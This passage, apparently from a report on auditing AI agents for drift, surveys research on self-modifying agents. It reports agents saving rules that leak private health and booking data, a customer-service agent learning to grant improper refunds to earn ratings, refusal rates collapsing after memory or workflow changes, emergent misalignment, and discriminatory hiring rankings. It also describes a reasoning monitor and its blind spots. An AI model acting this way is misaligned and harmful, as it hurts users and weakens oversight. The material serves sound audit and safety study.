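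Short tests can also miss rare failures. An agent that departs from its goal at random, on average once in 1,000 steps, would complete ten runs of 30 steps without a departure 74% of the time, but it would have a 63% chance of at least one departure in its next 1,000 steps. These figures assume that the steps are independent. The takeover experiments suggest that they aren't, since one departure left in the history makes the next more likely.

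Failing within hours is therefore good evidence that an agent is unsafe to leave alone for months, but passing is only weak evidence that it is safe. An auditor can get better evidence by starting from the agent's real situation. Six months into the deployment, she could copy the recruitment agent's messages, notes and settings into a closed test environment, then apply pressure from invented managers or change the goal to see whether the agent adapts. The copy would include whatever the agent has inherited or lost, and any changes it carries from one task to the next. The agent might still recognise the test, and the invented managers may be less persuasive than the real ones.

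## Experiments on agents that rewrite their own memory, tools or weights

The notes and settings in that copy matter because the agent may have written many of them itself. A self-modifying agent, which many papers call "self-evolving", rewrites its own memory, instructions, tools or weights based on experience. Operators generally want this because an agent that records what worked tends to do better next time, but it can also record its mistakes. Drift within one long task may end with the task, while a bad rule in a saved file affects every later task that loads the file.

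### How a useful lesson becomes a lasting fault

Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026), in *SEABENCH*, studied agents that can rewrite everything except their weights. A fault typically develops as follows.

1. The agent finishes a task, and the user or an automatic checker complains that something is missing.
2. The agent reflects on the complaint and logs a lesson.
3. It turns the lesson into something permanent, such as a line in its instruction file, a memory or a piece of code that it can run again.
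4. In a later task with a different recipient or purpose, it applies the lesson anyway.

In one simulation, GPT 5.6 Luna worked as personal assistant to a fictional woman named Alice. It wrote a tool for assembling trip plans that showed full booking references unless the agent chose to hide them. Hiding them by default would have been safer. When Alice later wanted a reply to her hiking club, the agent prepared a version with the references hidden, but its answer also included a version that showed them.

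Grok 4.3 wrote itself a much broader rule that let it share health, financial and insurance details in any request about family coordination. It then drafted a message telling a friend that Alice might be late for dinner. The draft named Alice's doctor, her clinic and the medical examination she was having that morning.

An agent can also save a judgement about a person. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent that infers once that someone is "likely low income" and uses that guess in every later interaction. No official record contains the guess, so a request to correct the records won't correct it. If the recruitment agent saved a note that an applicant seemed unreliable because she missed one call, the note could count against her every time she applied.

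### Safety before and after

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, looked for such faults in four parts of an agent: the model's weights, the memory, the tools, and the workflow (how the agent arranges and combines its calls to the model).

| What changed | What the test measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights: a small model trained on coding problems that it set itself | Safe answers | More than 62.75% | 59.5% |
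| Memory: a coding agent saved strategies from three rounds of programming tasks | Refusals to write harmful code | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Memory: assistants received records of past cases and the feedback they earned | Answers that harmed the user or the business | 0% | 71.8% |
| Tools: agents made a tool for one task and could reuse it in a riskier one | Unsafe handling of the second task | No comparison | 65.5% |
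| Workflow: software rearranged an agent's steps to improve its code | Refusals to write harmful code | 36.3% | 5.6% |

The test of the assistants used seven models and 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In one medical case, a user had been shot, and Gemini 2.5 Pro offered only reassurance and a suggestion to breathe deeply. The researchers wrote the records by hand, so the 71.8% figure shows what a misleading memory can do but is weak evidence of how often agents acquire one.

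In one experiment, a customer-service agent built up its own memory over 100 rounds with simulated customers. It stayed safe for the first 50 rounds. Then it granted an unreasonable refund request, received a high rating, and began to treat refunds as a way to earn ratings. By round 60 its safety had collapsed. In models that retrained themselves, safety fell more gradually, declining steadily over 200 training steps. An auditor who tests every quarter could miss a sudden change for months, so it would make sense to retest whenever the agent saves an important new rule.

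The workflow result can be explained without any change in the model. The rearranged workflow makes three separate attempts at each task, then combines them into one answer. If a single attempt refuses 36.3% of the time and the attempts are independent, all three refuse only 0.363³, or 4.8%, of the time. A combining step that prefers any answer to a refusal would therefore explain nearly all of the fall in the refusal rate to 5.6%. Shao and colleagues found that the combining step tended to choose the more detailed answer, which was sometimes the more harmful one.

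The tool result is harder to interpret because there is no measure of how often the eight models would have handled the second task in each of the 25 pairs unsafely without first having a chance to make a tool. In one example, an agent made a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer data, then used it on medical records, where it left in the ages and postcodes that could identify patients. Agents were also poor at vetting other people's tools. The best of six models refused only 7.28% of 371 software packages containing hidden malicious code, though explicitly telling it to check for safety raised this to 69.0%.

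A simple instruction helped with memory too. When the prompt told agents to treat past cases as references and decide independently, harmful answers fell from 71.8% to 51.4%, a useful improvement that still left about half of the answers harmful.

### A twin that cannot change itself

Testing an agent before and after it modifies itself can show that it has become less safe, but Das and colleagues argue that this can't trace a particular failure to something the agent saved. So they paired each agent with a copy that had the same model and starting files but couldn't modify itself. If only the self-modifying agent fails a test, the cause must be either its changes or chance.

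The benchmark has 48 sequences of tasks, one for each combination of three places where the agent may write (instruction files, memory or tools), four areas of activity and four kinds of harm. The harms are revealing private information, carrying information or permissions into the wrong setting, stating guesses as facts, and skipping a required confirmation. Each sequence begins with five tasks during which the agent can modify itself. The researchers then switch this ability off and run five safety tests, all of which the agent can complete without breaking a safety rule. They ran 720 of these tests in total across three models (Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna).

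The self-modifying agents completed 47.2% of the test tasks, compared with 35.7% for their twins. They did better in eight of the nine combinations of model and place where the agent wrote its changes. The exception was Kimi K2.5 with tools, where the agent's changes made its tools less useful for new tasks and completion fell by 12.5 percentage points. Operators are unlikely to give up self-modification because it usually made the agents more capable.

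The self-modifying agents also failed 316 of the 720 safety tests, while the twins failed none. Tools led to the most failures, 134 out of 240, compared with 93 for instruction files and 89 for memory. But none of the three was safest for every model. Memory produced both the lowest failure rate, 18.8% for Grok 4.3, and the highest, 70.0% for Kimi K2.5.

### Why the twins never failed

The twins' perfect record mostly reflects how the researchers chose the tests. For each sequence, they started with 12 candidate safety tests and kept five that the twin had completed safely. Software then rewrote each test up to five times, looking for a version that the self-modifying agent failed and the twin passed. Security testers search for weaknesses in the same way. Such a search can prove that a failure is possible, but the failure rate on the tests it finds does not estimate how often agents fail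 in ordinary use.

A fairer comparison covers every version that the search tried, including those it discarded. The self-modifying agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts, or 32.2%, and the twins failed 833, or 24.3%. Das and colleagues also counted the cases in which only one of the two failed, which is enough to fill in the rest:

| | Twin failed | Twin stayed safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Self-modifying agent failed** | 591 | 514 |
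| **Self-modifying agent stayed safe** | 242 | 2,088 |

More than half of the self-modifying agents' failures also occurred in their twins. If self-modification made no difference, the 514 and the 242 should be roughly equal. The difference is 272, or about eight failures per 100 attempts, which is substantial and too large to be chance. This may be an overestimate because the search steered towards tests that only the self-modifying agent would fail. Many of the 3,435 attempts used slightly different wordings of the same task, so they provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated tests would.

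Some of the prompts also strongly encourage the harmful answer. In the hiking club prompt, the user asks for all the booking references. In another, the user tells the assistant to put insurance numbers and bank details in a casual message to a friend about dinner, which most users wouldn't do. The twins received the same requests and stayed safe, so the saved rules probably did make a difference.

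### Reading the agent's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, so an auditor could look there for bad rules. Das and colleagues had another model label 480 reasoning traces from Kimi K2.5 without knowing the test outcomes. The twins kept a claim they had no evidence for in 43.3% of their traces, compared with 69.6% for the self-modifying agents. The twins overrode a safety limit in 20.8% of their traces, compared with 39.2% for the self-modifying agents.

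The researchers then built a monitor that looks for these patterns and has a second model check any suspected case. On 192 traces kept back for testing, it caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the failures caused by instruction files or memory, but only 54.8% of those caused by tools. When the fault is in a tool's code, as with the optional redaction, the reasoning before the tool runs can be sensible, so someone has to inspect the code or the output to find the fault.

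False alarms would be a bigger problem in ordinary use, where harmful outputs are presumably much rarer than the 41% in this test. If 100 of an agent's 10,000 outputs were harmful, a monitor with the same error rates would catch about 71 of them and wrongly flag about 960 safe ones. The monitor also needs the agent's full reasoning, which not every provider reveals. Grok 4.3's reasoning traces were encrypted, and the summaries available for GPT 5.6 Luna showed little difference between the agents and their twins.

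Discrimination may be even harder to find this way, since the biased decisions Karvonen and Marks examined came with reasoning that never mentioned race or gender.

### When training changes the weights

Further training on one task can change a model's behaviour far beyond that task. The self-training models that Shao and colleagues tested became less safe even when the training data contained nothing openly harmful. After practising computer use on tasks based on its own recent failures, one agent stopped refusing harmful or biased instructions and stopped avoiding fraudulent websites. A short round of safety training only partly restored the safety of the small model in the table, raising its share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%.

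*Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Jan Betley and colleagues, gives the best-known example of narrow training with broad effects. They trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. The trained model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as that AI should enslave humans. It did so about 20% of the time on a small set of questions chosen to bring out the effect. When the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a class, the effect disappeared. The first model had apparently learned something about what kind of assistant it was, as well as how to write insecure code.

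Betley and colleagues chose their training data deliberately, whereas a self-training agent produces its own. Training the recruitment agent on the retailer's past decisions, as a vendor might, falls between the two. Biased hiring decisions are subtler than sabotaged code, and training on them may not have such broad effects. Still, retesting the agent only on recruitment after such training would be a mistake.

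Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* (2025) offers a way to look for a shift in character inside the model. Like Karvonen and Marks's method for race, it finds a direction in the model's activations. The researchers prompt a model to show a trait, such as flattering the user, and then to show the opposite. The difference between the average activations in the two cases gives a direction v. If h₀ and h₁ are the model's average activations on the same test prompts before and after training, then

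shift = (h₁ − h₀)·v / |v|

A large positive shift suggests that the training has strengthened the trait. In experiments on two small open models, the size of the shift closely tracked how much more often the trained models showed traits such as flattery or malice. The method could warn a developer before users notice the change. But it measures only traits that someone thought to look for, and a retailer that rents its model can't see the activations.

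### Repetitive work and expressed attitudes

Ordinary working conditions may also change what an agent writes about its values. Free Systems' *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, published in February 2026 by Andy Hall, Alex Imas and Jeremy Nguyen, reports an experiment with 3,680 sessions on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model played "Worker C" on a four-person team and summarised a technical document. The manager accepted the work quickly in half the sessions and, in the rest, rejected adequate work five or six times without saying what was wrong. The researchers also varied the pay, the manager's manner and whether workers who performed poorly faced replacement, and then gave each model a survey of political attitudes.

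After the repeated rejections, the models were more likely to question the legitimacy of the system, and especially to agree that society needs radical restructuring. The researchers call this effect preference drift. Pay and the manager's manner made no big difference. The average shift was 2% to 5% along a seven-point scale. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was equivalent to 0.6 standard deviations, but even a small shift can reach that size when answers barely vary.

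In a smaller follow-up, agents wrote a note for a future instance of themselves, and new agents read these notes before doing easy work. Agents that read notes written after the repeated rejections expressed more critical attitudes on average, although their own work was pleasant. The notes mostly described what the work had been like and rarely mentioned politics, so an operator who searched them for political statements would have found almost nothing.

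If such attitudes lasted and affected an agent's decisions across many tasks, they would amount to value drift. The experiment doesn't show this, because it measured what the models wrote in surveys, tweets and opinion pieces, not how well or fairly they worked. The researchers accept that the models may have been playing the part of an overworked employee, and some outputs identified the situation as a study. The recruitment agent does plenty of repetitive work, but this is a problem for the retailer only if it changes how the agent treats applicants. The retailer could test this directly by having the agent rank the same applicants with and without its notes.

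### Discrimination in agents with memory

Several studies have measured discrimination in agents with memory, and one resembles the retailer's case. In *From Personalization to Prejudice*, Gharat, Agrawal and Patro (2025) simulated 1,000 recruiters, each with a record of whom they had shortlisted before. An agent built on GPT-4.1 summarised that record, wrote a search query and a job description, retrieved 20 candidates and ranked them. The researchers weighted each position r in the ranking by 1/log₂(r + 1), because recruiters give more attention to the top of a list. Under this weighting, the first candidate gets 14.2% of the attention and the last gets 3.2%.

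In one experiment, the agent had to start from ten men and ten women. Its ranking raised the men's share of attention from 53% to 58% if the recruiter had previously chosen men, and lowered it from 52% to 40% if the recruiter had chosen women. When the agent could use gender from the record, 60.5% of its queries mentioned a gender preference.

Removing explicit signs of gender from the records and profiles narrowed the gap. Men's share of attention fell from 68% to 56% among recruiters who had chosen men, and rose from 30% to 40% among those who had chosen women. Part of the remaining gap may reflect the professions involved, since the simulated recruiters' choices followed the balance of men and women in each. Words such as "actress" and "waitress" also remained as clues to gender. *Memories That Discriminate*, a related study of hiring agents, proposes adding fairness instructions while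 the agent works.

Bias can also build up as an agent's memory grows. *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which six models answered a series of 100 questions. In up to 30% of them, on average, the simulated user expressed a prejudice in passing, for instance by blaming an older colleague for being slow to learn. Every 20 questions, the researchers gave the agent paired-profile tests covering characteristics such as age and race. The agent could read its memory during these tests but couldn't add to it, so the tests didn't affect later results.

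Bias here is the standard deviation of the groups' average scores, so averages of 60, 70 and 80 points out of 100 give a bias of about 8.2. With one memory system and the highest rate of prejudiced questions, DeepSeek-V3.1's average across nine kinds of bias rose by 5.65 points over 80 questions, while Claude Haiku 3's rose by 0.72. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash also changed little.

When the user expressed only one kind of prejudice, other kinds of bias increased in 70.19% of comparisons. Random variation alone would produce an increase about half the time, so this is evidence that bias spreads, though not reliably. Prejudice about age often reduced the other biases. The most successful remedy was a separate model that checked each retrieved memory and attached a warning to biased ones. It roughly halved the growth in bias when the checker was DeepSeek-V3.1, but a much smaller checker gave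 inconsistent results.

In both experiments, the prejudice came from simulated people. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, show that a model can also develop its own. They had models assign tasks to members of invented groups that did not differ, but the models came to assign different groups to different tasks, and did so less fairly than human participants. Newer and larger models were worse. The explanation resembles the urn in the policing example, since a model that explores too little judges a whole group by a few early results. Most remedies had little effect, but rewarding the models for exploring consistently reduced the problem.

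None of these four studies compares an agent that rewrites its own rules or tools with a frozen copy of itself. Das and colleagues used frozen copies, but discrimination is not one of the four harms in their benchmark. The evidence therefore gives good reason to expect that self-modification can create disparities, but it doesn't show how large they would be in an agent like the retailer's.

### Freezing a copy at launch

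The retailer could measure this itself by saving a complete copy of the recruitment agent at launch, including its prompts, memory, tools and exact model version. At each later audit, the auditor would copy the live agent into a closed environment and switch off the copy's ability to save anything. The auditor would then give this copy and the launch copy the same invented applications and the same tests of whether they keep their assigned goal. The auditor should run each copy several times to measure how much its results vary by chance.

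Suppose the frozen copy invites 50% of men and 49% of women, while the live one invites 55% and 44%. The live agent's impact ratio is exactly 0.8, so it just meets the four-fifths threshold, and an auditor without the frozen copy might see nothing to investigate. The comparison shows that the ratio has fallen from 0.98 since launch. The auditor would still need to test both copies against a fixed standard, because any bias the agent had from the start will be in both. The method also depends on the provider keeping the original model available.

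If the live copy does worse, the auditor next needs to find out why. Das and colleagues point out that comparing their twins can only show the effect of self-modification as a whole, and that tracing the decline to one saved item requires two agents that differ only in that item. The auditor can create such a pair by deleting one rule or tool and running the tests again. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) similarly tests one agent with either no memory or one of nine short memories, such as the user's occupation.

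An agent that has run for six months may have saved hundreds of items, too many to delete one by one, so the auditor should read them first. Das and colleagues found that failures often followed from rules that applied to all future tasks and from memories that had lost the context in which they were true. The auditor should also look for tools with optional safeguards and rules that let the agent assume approval. In the recruitment agent's files, "prefer people who can start on Monday" may have been a sensible response to one store's emergency in March. Without the store and the date, it becomes a national hiring policy that disadvantages anyone who has to give notice.

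## Questionnaires for models and judgements from the public

Comparing a live agent with its frozen copy takes hundreds of test applications. Asking both copies about their values would take much less work, if the answers were a good guide to their behavior. Auditors also have reason to ask people, because no software test can determine which disparities are harmful or which values an agent ought to have.

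### How a stance test works

The simplest questionnaire for a model is a multiple-choice survey written for people. A stance test instead lets the model answer in its own words and then classifies the answer. Real conversations also contain evidence of a model's values, but an auditor can repeat a questionnaire word for word. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, used a stance test to follow small models through training:

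1. They collected 550 questions that call for a judgement, 50 on each of 11 topics. One question on immigration is "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?"
2. The model answered each question five times.
3. For each answer, GPT-4o estimated the probability that it supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral.
4. The researchers averaged these probabilities over all the answers on a topic, which gives three numbers that add up to 1.
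5. They repeated the test on copies of the model saved during training, known as checkpoints.

Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 answers and found 92% agreement with GPT-4o's classifications.

Let v_t(s) be the average probability of stance s at checkpoint t. Between an earlier checkpoint t and a later one t′,

drift magnitude = v_t′(s) − v_t(s)

drift time = (steps until v(s) comes close to its highest or lowest point) / (all steps from t to t′)

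"Close" means within the 95% confidence interval of that extreme point. If support for immigration rises from 0.30 to a peak of 0.45 over 1,000 steps and comes close to the peak after 90 steps, the drift magnitude is 0.15 and the drift time is 0.09.

The averages can hide changes. If a model's answers support immigration on 25 questions and oppose it on the other 25, and training reverses every answer, the drift magnitude is zero. An auditor should keep the answers to individual questions as well as the averages.

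### Which stage of training sets the answers

Developers usually use two stages to train a model to follow instructions. The model first learns to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then learns from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better (preference training). Bhatia and colleagues put four Llama-3 and Qwen-3 models through both stages and found that supervised fine-tuning set most of the values the models expressed.

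The choice of fine-tuning data made a large difference. After fine-tuning on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, Llama-3-3B's probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, with a drift time of only 0.09. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions, the same model's probability of a neutral answer rose by only 0.01, while its probability of a supportive answer rose by 0.15. These shifts matched the most common stance in each dataset. Among the examples related to the test topics, 72.3% of WildChat's were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. Developers use both datasets mainly to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them opinions.

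Preference training with two widely used datasets usually had a much smaller effect. The researchers call it minimal, which understates some of their results. One method raised support on climate change by 0.27, more than Alpaca had raised support for immigration.

The effect was generally small, apparently because the two answers in most pairs expressed similar values and differed in style. The researchers also had another model, Qwen2.5-72B, write 9,453 new pairs, each with one supportive and one opposing answer. Training on these pairs with direct preference optimisation raised support for immigration by 0.53. Another method, which penalises the model for moving away from its fine-tuned version, did not change support. So preference training can change a model's values if the answers in each pair express different values and the method allows it.

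If a vendor fine-tunes the recruitment agent's model on the retailer's past decisions, the model may pick up opinions along with the skill, possibly early in training. That is a good reason to run a stance test before and after fine-tuning. But the models in this study had at most 8 billion parameters, and commercial training is larger and more complicated.

### The same dilemma in another form

Changing the form of a question can also change the score. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (Jotautaitė, Phuong and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write 1,079 moral dilemmas, each with six possible actions. Each action reflected one moral concern: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity or liberty. The researchers asked models of that period whether they would take a single action, and which they would choose from two, three or all six. Covering every combination takes 6 + 15 + 20 + 1 = 42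 questions per dilemma.

GPT-4o rarely chose the sanctity option from a longer list but agreed to it fairly often when it was presented alone. Those answers are compatible, since someone can accept an option and still prefer another. Llama-3-70b's answers are harder to reconcile, because it often chose the authority option from a list but rejected it when it was presented alone. An auditor who switched formats between two audits could mistake the effect of the format for drift in the model's values.

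*Incoherent by Design?* (2026) found contradictions in models' answers even when the scenario and the ethical framework stayed the same. They appeared in up to 78% of comparisons in the most extreme setting, though the paper used only a few scenarios. An auditor needs to set the questionnaire's wording and format in advance, and to repeat all of it on an unchanged model to measure how much the answers vary by chance.

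### Stated and revealed preferences

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices imply. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, applied the distinction to models. They asked 23 general questions in ten wordings each, then described specific situations in which the model had to choose. Their basic measure is

D = |P(principle in the situation) − P(principle in general)|

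If a model endorses a principle in nine of ten wordings but follows it in only half the situations, D is 0.4. D averaged 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Some of this gap comes from the questions themselves. GPT-4.1 agreed with the general statement that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, but would not swerve a car into two people to save five. The general statement covered sacrificing only one person, so the two answers don't necessarily conflict. Another general question was whether people care more about looks than money when choosing a partner, which is a factual question about people rather than a question about the model's own values.

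In the situations that followed that question, the model chose the more attractive partner when told that it was Peter and the richer one when told that it was Kate. It explained the second choice in terms of compatibility, without mentioning gender. This comparison works as a paired-profile test regardless of what the model said beforehand.

Gu and colleagues left Claude 3.7 Sonnet out of the comparison because it gave neutral answers to 84% of the general questions. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, show how much such answers matter. For each of 24 models, they ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, once from abstract comparisons and once from the model's choices in 3,000 dilemmas. They then calculated the correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if they are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated.

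When Llama-3.1-405B had to pick a side every time, the correlation was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "equal" or "depends" in the abstract comparisons and the researchers dropped those answers. When the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, many models' correlations fell to zero or below because few clear choices remained. The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on which answers the test allows.

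Neutral answers are also results. If a model's answer to whether age should play a part in hiring shifts from "no" to "it depends", an auditor who drops neutral answers will miss an important change.

Telling a model to follow its own stated ranking does not reliably close the gap. When Mahajan and colleagues put each model's ranking in its system prompt, the correlation often fell, and it fell consistently for the Claude models. Listing company values in the recruitment agent's prompt therefore does not guarantee that its decisions will follow them.

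### From answers to an agent's work

*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared models' stated priorities with their medical decisions. For each patient, a model could diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer the decision. The researchers asked the model how much worse a missed illness was than a false alarm, and how bad it was to defer. They also calculated which answers would best explain the model's decisions, given its own estimates of how likely the illness was.

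Suppose a missed illness counts four times as much as a false alarm, and the model is not allowed to defer. If the probability of illness is p, the expected loss is 4p for ruling it out and 1 − p for diagnosing it. The model should then diagnose the illness whenever p is above 20%.

The weights that the models reported matched 24% to 60% of their decisions, while the calculated weights matched 61% to 82%. The comparison favours the calculated weights because the researchers fitted them to those same decisions. Even so, the weights that GPT-5 with minimal reasoning reported matched fewer than a third of its decisions, which is worse than picking one of the three options at random. A retailer that wants to know how its agent weighs a wrong rejection against a bad hire should calculate this from the agent's decisions.

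A model's preferences can also be consistent without affecting the quality of its work. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked seven models to choose between outcomes, such as saving the lives of people of different nationalities or religions. A ranking fitted to each model's choices predicted, on average, 94% of its held-out choices. The researchers then gave the models writing tasks and told them that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their work won a competition. Judges who didn't know the outcome preferred the work done for a highly ranked one 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. When the researchers instead urged the models to do well, the judges preferred the resulting work 76.8% of the time.

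Other experiments did find that a model's values affected its work. In *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026), coding agents graded answers that all came from one model but were labelled with the names of different models. The agents gave higher scores to answers labelled with the names of more capable models, mostly without indicating that the labels had influenced them. Telling the agents to grade fairly removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In an exploratory test, models also tried harder to complete a money transfer when they favoured the recipient.

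The difference may be because the sponsor's reward was unrelated to the writing, whereas the labels and the recipient were part of the task. In hiring, the applicants are part of the task, so the result on writing gives little reassurance that an agent's preferences between groups won't affect its decisions.

An agent's measured values also depend on its scaffold. In *Agent-ValueBench*, Dong, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models tasks in which two values conflicted, then scored what the agents did. The same model showed different priorities in multiple-choice questions and in agent tasks. Moving GPT-5.4 from a basic scaffold to Codex raised its score for discomfort with ambiguity from 4.08 to 8.48. The researchers conclude that changing the scaffold matters about as much as changing the model family, but they compare changes in single values with differences between averages over many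 values, which naturally vary less. Models can also differ widely on a single value. For respect for authority, Gemini 3 Flash scored 2.09 and Grok 4.20 scored 7.80.

Even rankings of models' values based on their actions depend on the tasks. Privacy ranked between 12th and 14th of 14 everyday values for every model Dong and colleagues tested, but Saebo and colleagues found that some coding agents broke their instructions in order to protect it.

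The largest comparison of models' self-reports with records of their work covers personality rather than values. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) examined 27,803 records of agents built on 80 models. Traits inferred from these records had an average absolute correlation of only 0.11 with the models' self-reports, compared with about 0.30 for matching traits in people.

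A stable questionnaire score shows only that a model still gives similar answers to those questions in that format. It may show even less about the recruitment agent if an auditor questions the model alone, because the agent's six months of saved notes can't affect the answers, even if they affect who gets an interview. Auditors should therefore put the questions to a copy of the whole agent, with its memory and tools. A changed score would then be a reason to run paired-profile tests, but auditors shouldn't skip those tests just because the score is unchanged.

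### Asking the public which disparities matter

Once an auditor has found hundreds of disparities, someone has to decide which to investigate first. Alexander and colleagues tested whether members of the public could help. They had built their 506 scenarios from the 17 areas of daily life in the American Time Use Survey, from childcare to dealing with government services. They showed pairs drawn from 306 of these scenarios to 500 American adults, who made 8,010 choices about which scenario in a pair deserved priority in a review of AI bias.

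When different people saw the same pair, they chose the same case 52.9% of the time, against 50% by chance. Agreement this low is still consistent with a modest majority view. If 62% of people preferred one case in every pair and 38% the other, two people would agree about 52.9% of the time (0.62² + 0.38²). Across all the choices, 36 cases came out clearly above average and 34 clearly below, a total of 70, compared with about 17 when the researchers shuffled the choices at random.

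The size of a disparity affected its priority only when the groups were political. People gave more weight to high stakes, and to cases in which every simulated member of a group made the same choice. The area of life explained only 6.4% of the variation. An auditor who ranks cases only by the size of the disparity, or checks only areas such as health and education, will therefore miss some cases that the public wants reviewed.

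A more serious difficulty is that some participants treated results about simulated characters as traits of real people. They did so in 45 of the 451 usable explanations, even though the researchers had told them that the characters were simulated. Those 45 came from 24 of the 88 people whose explanations the researchers analysed. One participant wondered whether Native Americans were less "tech savvy" because the simulated ones preferred to shop in person.

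In another case, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off a siren when a stranger came to the door. One participant objected that this made women look fearful, and another found it realistic. Thirteen explanations defended a disparity because it fit a stereotype, and nine rejected a disparity because it contradicted one. If the recruitment agent steered women away from night shifts, some judges might see no need for a review because they expected that result.

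The choices also don't measure harm directly. Participants had to pick one case from each pair, so a case that ranked low seemed less urgent than others but may still be harmful.

### Including the people affected

Cases about gender received the lowest priority. One case, in which every non-binary character made their own name tag instead of taking a printed one, ranked 276th out of 306. Some participants found the behaviour believable, and a few rejected the idea of non-binary people altogether.

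A small group can do little to change such a ranking. Suppose 490 of 500 judges choose a case 40% of the time, and the other ten, who belong to the affected group, choose it every time. If all the judges see the case equally often, the overall rate rises only to 41.2%. Alexander and colleagues recommend deliberately including the communities that a case portrays and recording disagreement. They also suggest asking people whether they would want an agent to make decisions for them based on their race.

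People affected by a decision often know about consequences that others miss. A disabled applicant can explain what happens when an agent fails to offer an adjustment for an interview, and a parent can explain why they can't work a shift that looks convenient. But members of a group disagree with one another, and they can also accept generalisations about themselves, as one participant did when they explained a result by writing that "us Conservatives are patient".

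An auditor should ask affected people which harms to look for and how serious those harms are, and report their answers separately from everyone else's. The auditor should use experiments and records, not these answers, to determine whether the agent treats affected people differently. A large disparity needs investigating even if nobody surveyed objects to it.

### Values that change between audits

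Public values can change greatly. According to the polling firm Gallup, 4% of Americans approved of marriage between black and white people in 1958, and 94% did in 2021. Gallup changed its wording as the language of race changed, so even a long-running survey is not a perfectly fixed measure. An agent that matched majority opinion in 1958 would have been prejudiced then and would be far from majority opinion now.

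Values also differ between places. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, reports that models are consistently biased towards Western norms. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023), Durmus and colleagues compared a model's answers with surveys from many countries and found that the answers were closest to opinions in the United States and some European and South American countries. If 80% of people accept a hiring practice in one country and 20% in another, the average of 50% describes neither country, so a retailer operating in both needs a separate result for each.

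For these reasons, an audit needs a dated statement of the values it tests against. Suppose the retailer asks potential applicants how many points out of 100, at most, an agent should deduct for a one-year gap in employment. The typical answer falls from 6 points in 2026 to 3 in 2028, while the agent's actual deduction falls from 5 points to 4.

| | 2026 standard: at most 6 points | 2028 standard: at most 3 points |
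|---|---|---|
| **2026 agent: 5 points** | Pass | Fail |
| **2028 agent: 4 points** | Pass | Fail |

If an agent improves between two audits but public expectations rise faster, it can pass the first audit and fail the second. An auditor who used only the current standard each time might conclude that the agent had got worse. Testing both versions of the agent against both standards separates changes in the agent from changes in the standard. The new standard is still a good reason to change the agent, provided that someone with the authority to do so makes the change openly.

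The statement should include the exact questions, the date, who answered and how far groups disagreed. It should also specify what result counts as a failure, and who may revise the standard and when. Fixing the revision date in advance, with an exception for changes in the law, would keep the retailer from relaxing the standard after a bad result. Legal protections should stay in force whatever the survey results, because a majority may accept discrimination against a minority.

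Old standards remain useful after a revision, partly because people increasingly form their opinions with help from the models that auditors are testing. If public opinion moved towards a model's answers, the model would score better on each new survey without changing.

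## Repeating the same bias audit a year later

To measure how much an agent has changed between two audits, an auditor has to give it exactly the same test both times. Researchers first tried this on served models, which customers rent from a provider by name. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. When asked whether a number was prime, the March version was right 84.0% of the time and the June version 51.1%.

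The prompt asked GPT-4 for step-by-step reasoning, but while the March version wrote 638 characters on average, the June version wrote about four, in effect a bare "No". The June version called 98.7% of the numbers composite, and half of them were, so it was bound to score about 50%, which doesn't show that GPT-4 had become worse at arithmetic. GPT-3.5 improved on the same questions, from 49.6% to 76.2%. A different score shows that something has changed, but an auditor has to read the answers to find out what. Testing on only two dates can also miss changes in between, which is why *ChatLog* (2023) re-tested ChatGPT monthly and daily.

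### One audit on three dates

Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, repeated an audit for bias over 13 months. A model plays a venture capitalist, reads a short pitch for a language-learning app, and decides whether to invest and how many euros to offer. The pitch stays the same, but the founder varies in three ways:

- gender, shown by the first name and pronouns
- origin (White American, French, Han Chinese, Latinx, Kurdish or Roma), with three names for each gender
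- university, which is either prestigious (Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua) or less so (Utah, Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology)

This gives 216 possible founders. Each run covers all of them 25 times, which takes 5,400 calls to the model. Facchini ran four models on 14 September 2025, six on 14 September 2026, and six again five weeks later, this time also running each model on five other pitches. The total was 248,400 calls. The prompts on the first two dates were identical to the last character, so wording can't explain any change in the results between those dates.

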